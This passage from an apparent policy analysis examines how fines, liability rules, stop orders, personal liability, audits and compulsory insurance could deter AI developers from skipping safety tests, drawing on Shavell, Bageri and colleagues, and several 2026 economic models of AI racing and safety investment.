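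That calculation assumes the developer pays for any accident, however careful it was. If it pays only when it has been careless, taking the precaution frees it from liability. It then compares a certain cost of $150 million with a 10% chance of losing $2 billion, which averages $200 million, and takes the precaution. Shavell shows that the two rules differ in this way generally. A rule based on fault can lead companies to take proper care even if their assets are too small to cover the harm, though not if they have very few assets. A fine for failing to follow a safety framework works similarly, since a developer that follows the framework owes nothing.

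None of the maximums in the tables would bankrupt the developer with $30 billion in revenue. The judgment-proof problem arises with catastrophes instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, puts their possible damage at hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

Trout asked which AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Those judgements are based on finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers could survive now.

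Trout concluded that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, and he thinks the race for market share matters more. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the compulsory insurance he recommends, but this conclusion weakens an argument for insurance that he had made himself.

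### Is revenue the right base?

Companies break rules for profit, but turnover-based fines don't depend on profit. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) uses cartels to make the economic case against such fines and finds that they cause three distortions.

**Low margins.** When fines are based on revenue, two companies that make the same illegal profit can face very different fines if one needs far more sales to earn it. Among companies convicted in European cartel cases, revenue ranged from about 6 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass to 117 times at Panasonic, so the fine for the same illegal profit could be about 20 times as large for Panasonic. For an AI developer with $30 billion of revenue, a 3% fine would be $900 million, which is a tenth of its profit if it earns $9 billion and one and a half times its profit if it earns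 $600 million.

**Diversified groups.** When the maximum fine is a percentage of total turnover, it rises with revenue from businesses that had nothing to do with the breach. If the developer in the example belonged to a group with $300 billion in revenue, the maximum for the same untested model would be $9 billion instead of $900 million. Bageri and colleagues worry that such caps could discourage companies from entering new markets, though they doubt this happens often.

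A cartel that expects to lose a share of its revenue has a reason to sell less at a higher price, because doing so reduces both the expected loss and its production costs. In one illustration, a 40% chance of losing 30% of revenue raises the cartel's price from 65 to about 67, and consumers lose 11% of the benefit they would have had under an ordinary monopoly.

The effect on prices should be much weaker for AI. A one-in-four chance of a 3% fine costs an average of 0.75% of revenue, which would affect prices about as much as a rise of less than 1% in the cost of serving each customer. The objections about margins and diversification matter more, and both apply to the EU AI Act.

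The main argument for basing fines on revenue rather than profit is that revenue appears in audited accounts and grows with the company, while profit depends on accounting choices and is often negative in this industry. According to Trout, OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost an estimated $5 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue would have been $111 million, while a fine set as a percentage of profit would have been zero.

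Bageri and colleagues accept that revenue is easier to use, but argue that economists can now estimate a cartel's profit with reasonable confidence. They prefer the American limit for cartel fines, which is $100 million, twice the gain or twice the loss to victims, whichever is highest. A limit based on gain would be harder to apply to AI, because the gain from skipping a safety test depends on what competitors would have done in the meantime, whereas a cartel's overcharge shows up as a difference in price. A fine of twice the gain also deters only if punishment is more likely than not, since otherwise the expected fine is no larger than the gain.

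Because 3% is a cap rather than a fixed rate, the Commission can base the fine on the seriousness of the breach and the gain from it, and use revenue only to set the limit. The distortions become serious if the Commission starts from the percentage instead, or if a small group's cap is too low to allow an adequate fine.

### What the 2026 models assume

Several 2026 papers model AI companies' incentives mathematically. None estimates how large a regulator's fine would have to be to deter a breach, but their assumptions show what such an estimate would need.

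The closest study is *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In its setup, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which lose money when the model causes accidents. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it cannot charge its customers for the full benefit. A compulsory minimum level of safety never reduces investment, but it changes nothing if it is no higher than what companies would choose anyway. The American state laws fit that case, since they stay close to what leading developers already did. Larger fines for accidents raise safety investment, but they also lower profits and may slow adoption.

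Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement with sufficiently large fines and leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. In the terms used above, this means assuming that F exceeds G / p, which is the point in dispute. Bulgaria's education ministry partly funded the research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that compete for a commercial prize and choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. Each gains from arriving first, but a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting all three would stretch that period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 6%.

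Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the developers respond by speeding up. If one developer slows down alone, the risk falls to 57%.

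G includes a better chance of winning the whole market, so a fine for skipping a test would have to outweigh that too. Even a fully effective fine would leave developers free to speed up in other ways. But the numbers are illustrative. The 75% is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the race it is meant to explain. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. Anthropic signed the accord, though the paper is critical of it.

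The developers in that model choose one speed and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time, and a disaster would end profits for both. When neither is ahead, they pause without any government rule if their AI models are only slightly beyond the safe level, but race if they are well beyond it. So a fine might be least needed early on and hardest to make effective later, when each company has already decided to race.

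Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models an "enforceable penalty ceiling" for sums that an AI provider promises a client by contract. These are not fines, but the arithmetic is similar. If a client can prove only half of all failures, the promised sum must be twice the loss to cover the client's loss on average, and courts may refuse to enforce that much. The client also can't collect more than the provider or its insurer can pay. In his model, if insurers withdraw for long enough, courts' willingness to enforce such promises can collapse and not recover when insurance returns. Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources and did not estimate it from data. He runs a compliance firm and sells a book based on this line of work.

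### Orders, prison, audits and compensation

**Orders to stop** can cost a developer as much as the largest fines. If an authority keeps the model in the example off the market for 180 days, the developer loses $900 million in profit, the same as the European maximum. An order also works against a company with no money, because it removes the company's ability to do harm instead of charging for the harm. For the same reason, an order doesn't have to be longer when detection is unlikely, whereas a fine has to be larger. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about imprisonment and extend it to businesses that lose the right to operate in a market.

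An order can delay a release only if the authority learns of the breach beforehand. If it learns of a skipped test a year later, it can only impose a fine or a recall. A mistaken ban also does more harm than a mistaken fine, because it deprives every customer of the product instead of just moving money from the company to the state. Orders also need a serious penalty for disobeying them, which South Korea's lack.

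**Personal liability** punishes the people who make the decisions. A personal fine may achieve little, because the company can pay it for the executive or raise their salary, but it cannot take on their prison sentence. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison can be justified even if the company is rich enough to pay the right fine, because a company can discipline its staff only through money, and an employee can lose only a limited amount. Prison is expensive and hard to undo, so it suits deliberate acts such as defying an emergency order better than disputed judgements about risk. The threat of prison could also make executives too cautious if they cannot tell in advance what counts as a crime.

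**Audits** raise p, the chance that a breach leads to a fine. With a fine of $225 million, the early release is profitable if one breach in four leads to a fine, but not if audits expose enough breaches to raise that share above two in three. Where legislators have already set the maximum fine, auditing is the main remaining way to strengthen deterrence. But audits cannot make a fine deter a breach if the fine is smaller than the gain. If auditors caught every untested release in Illinois and the state won every case, a developer that gained $150 million would still keep $149 million.

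An authority can also learn of breaches by charging lower fines to companies that report their own. If the fine is $900 million and the chance of punishment is one in four, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $225 million. Charging slightly less than that for a self-reported breach gives the company a reason to report, while the expected penalty barely changes. The authority saves the cost of an investigation and may learn of the danger in time to limit it. Under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, a reduced fine gives companies little reason to report.

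**Compensation** grows with the harm and goes to the victims. It relies on people knowing who hurt them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that harms from AI can be diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Where victims can identify the developer, having to pay for any accident would give it a financial reason to consider the remaining risk before each release. Fines don't give a developer that reason if it already meets every requirement in its framework, because it owes nothing however many models it releases, even if each one still carries some risk.

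Liability again fails when the developer cannot pay. Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before they start a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both can improve safety but may also shut out careful companies that have little money. Compulsory insurance tends to help if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it cannot, insurance can reduce safety, because the insurer covers the company's accidents without charging it more for being careless. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much the same access as an auditor.

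Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Each member would share the others' losses and so have a reason to watch them. But if insurers can cover at most $20 billion, a $100 billion accident would leave the developer owing $80 billion, and the victims or the state would bear whatever it could not pay.
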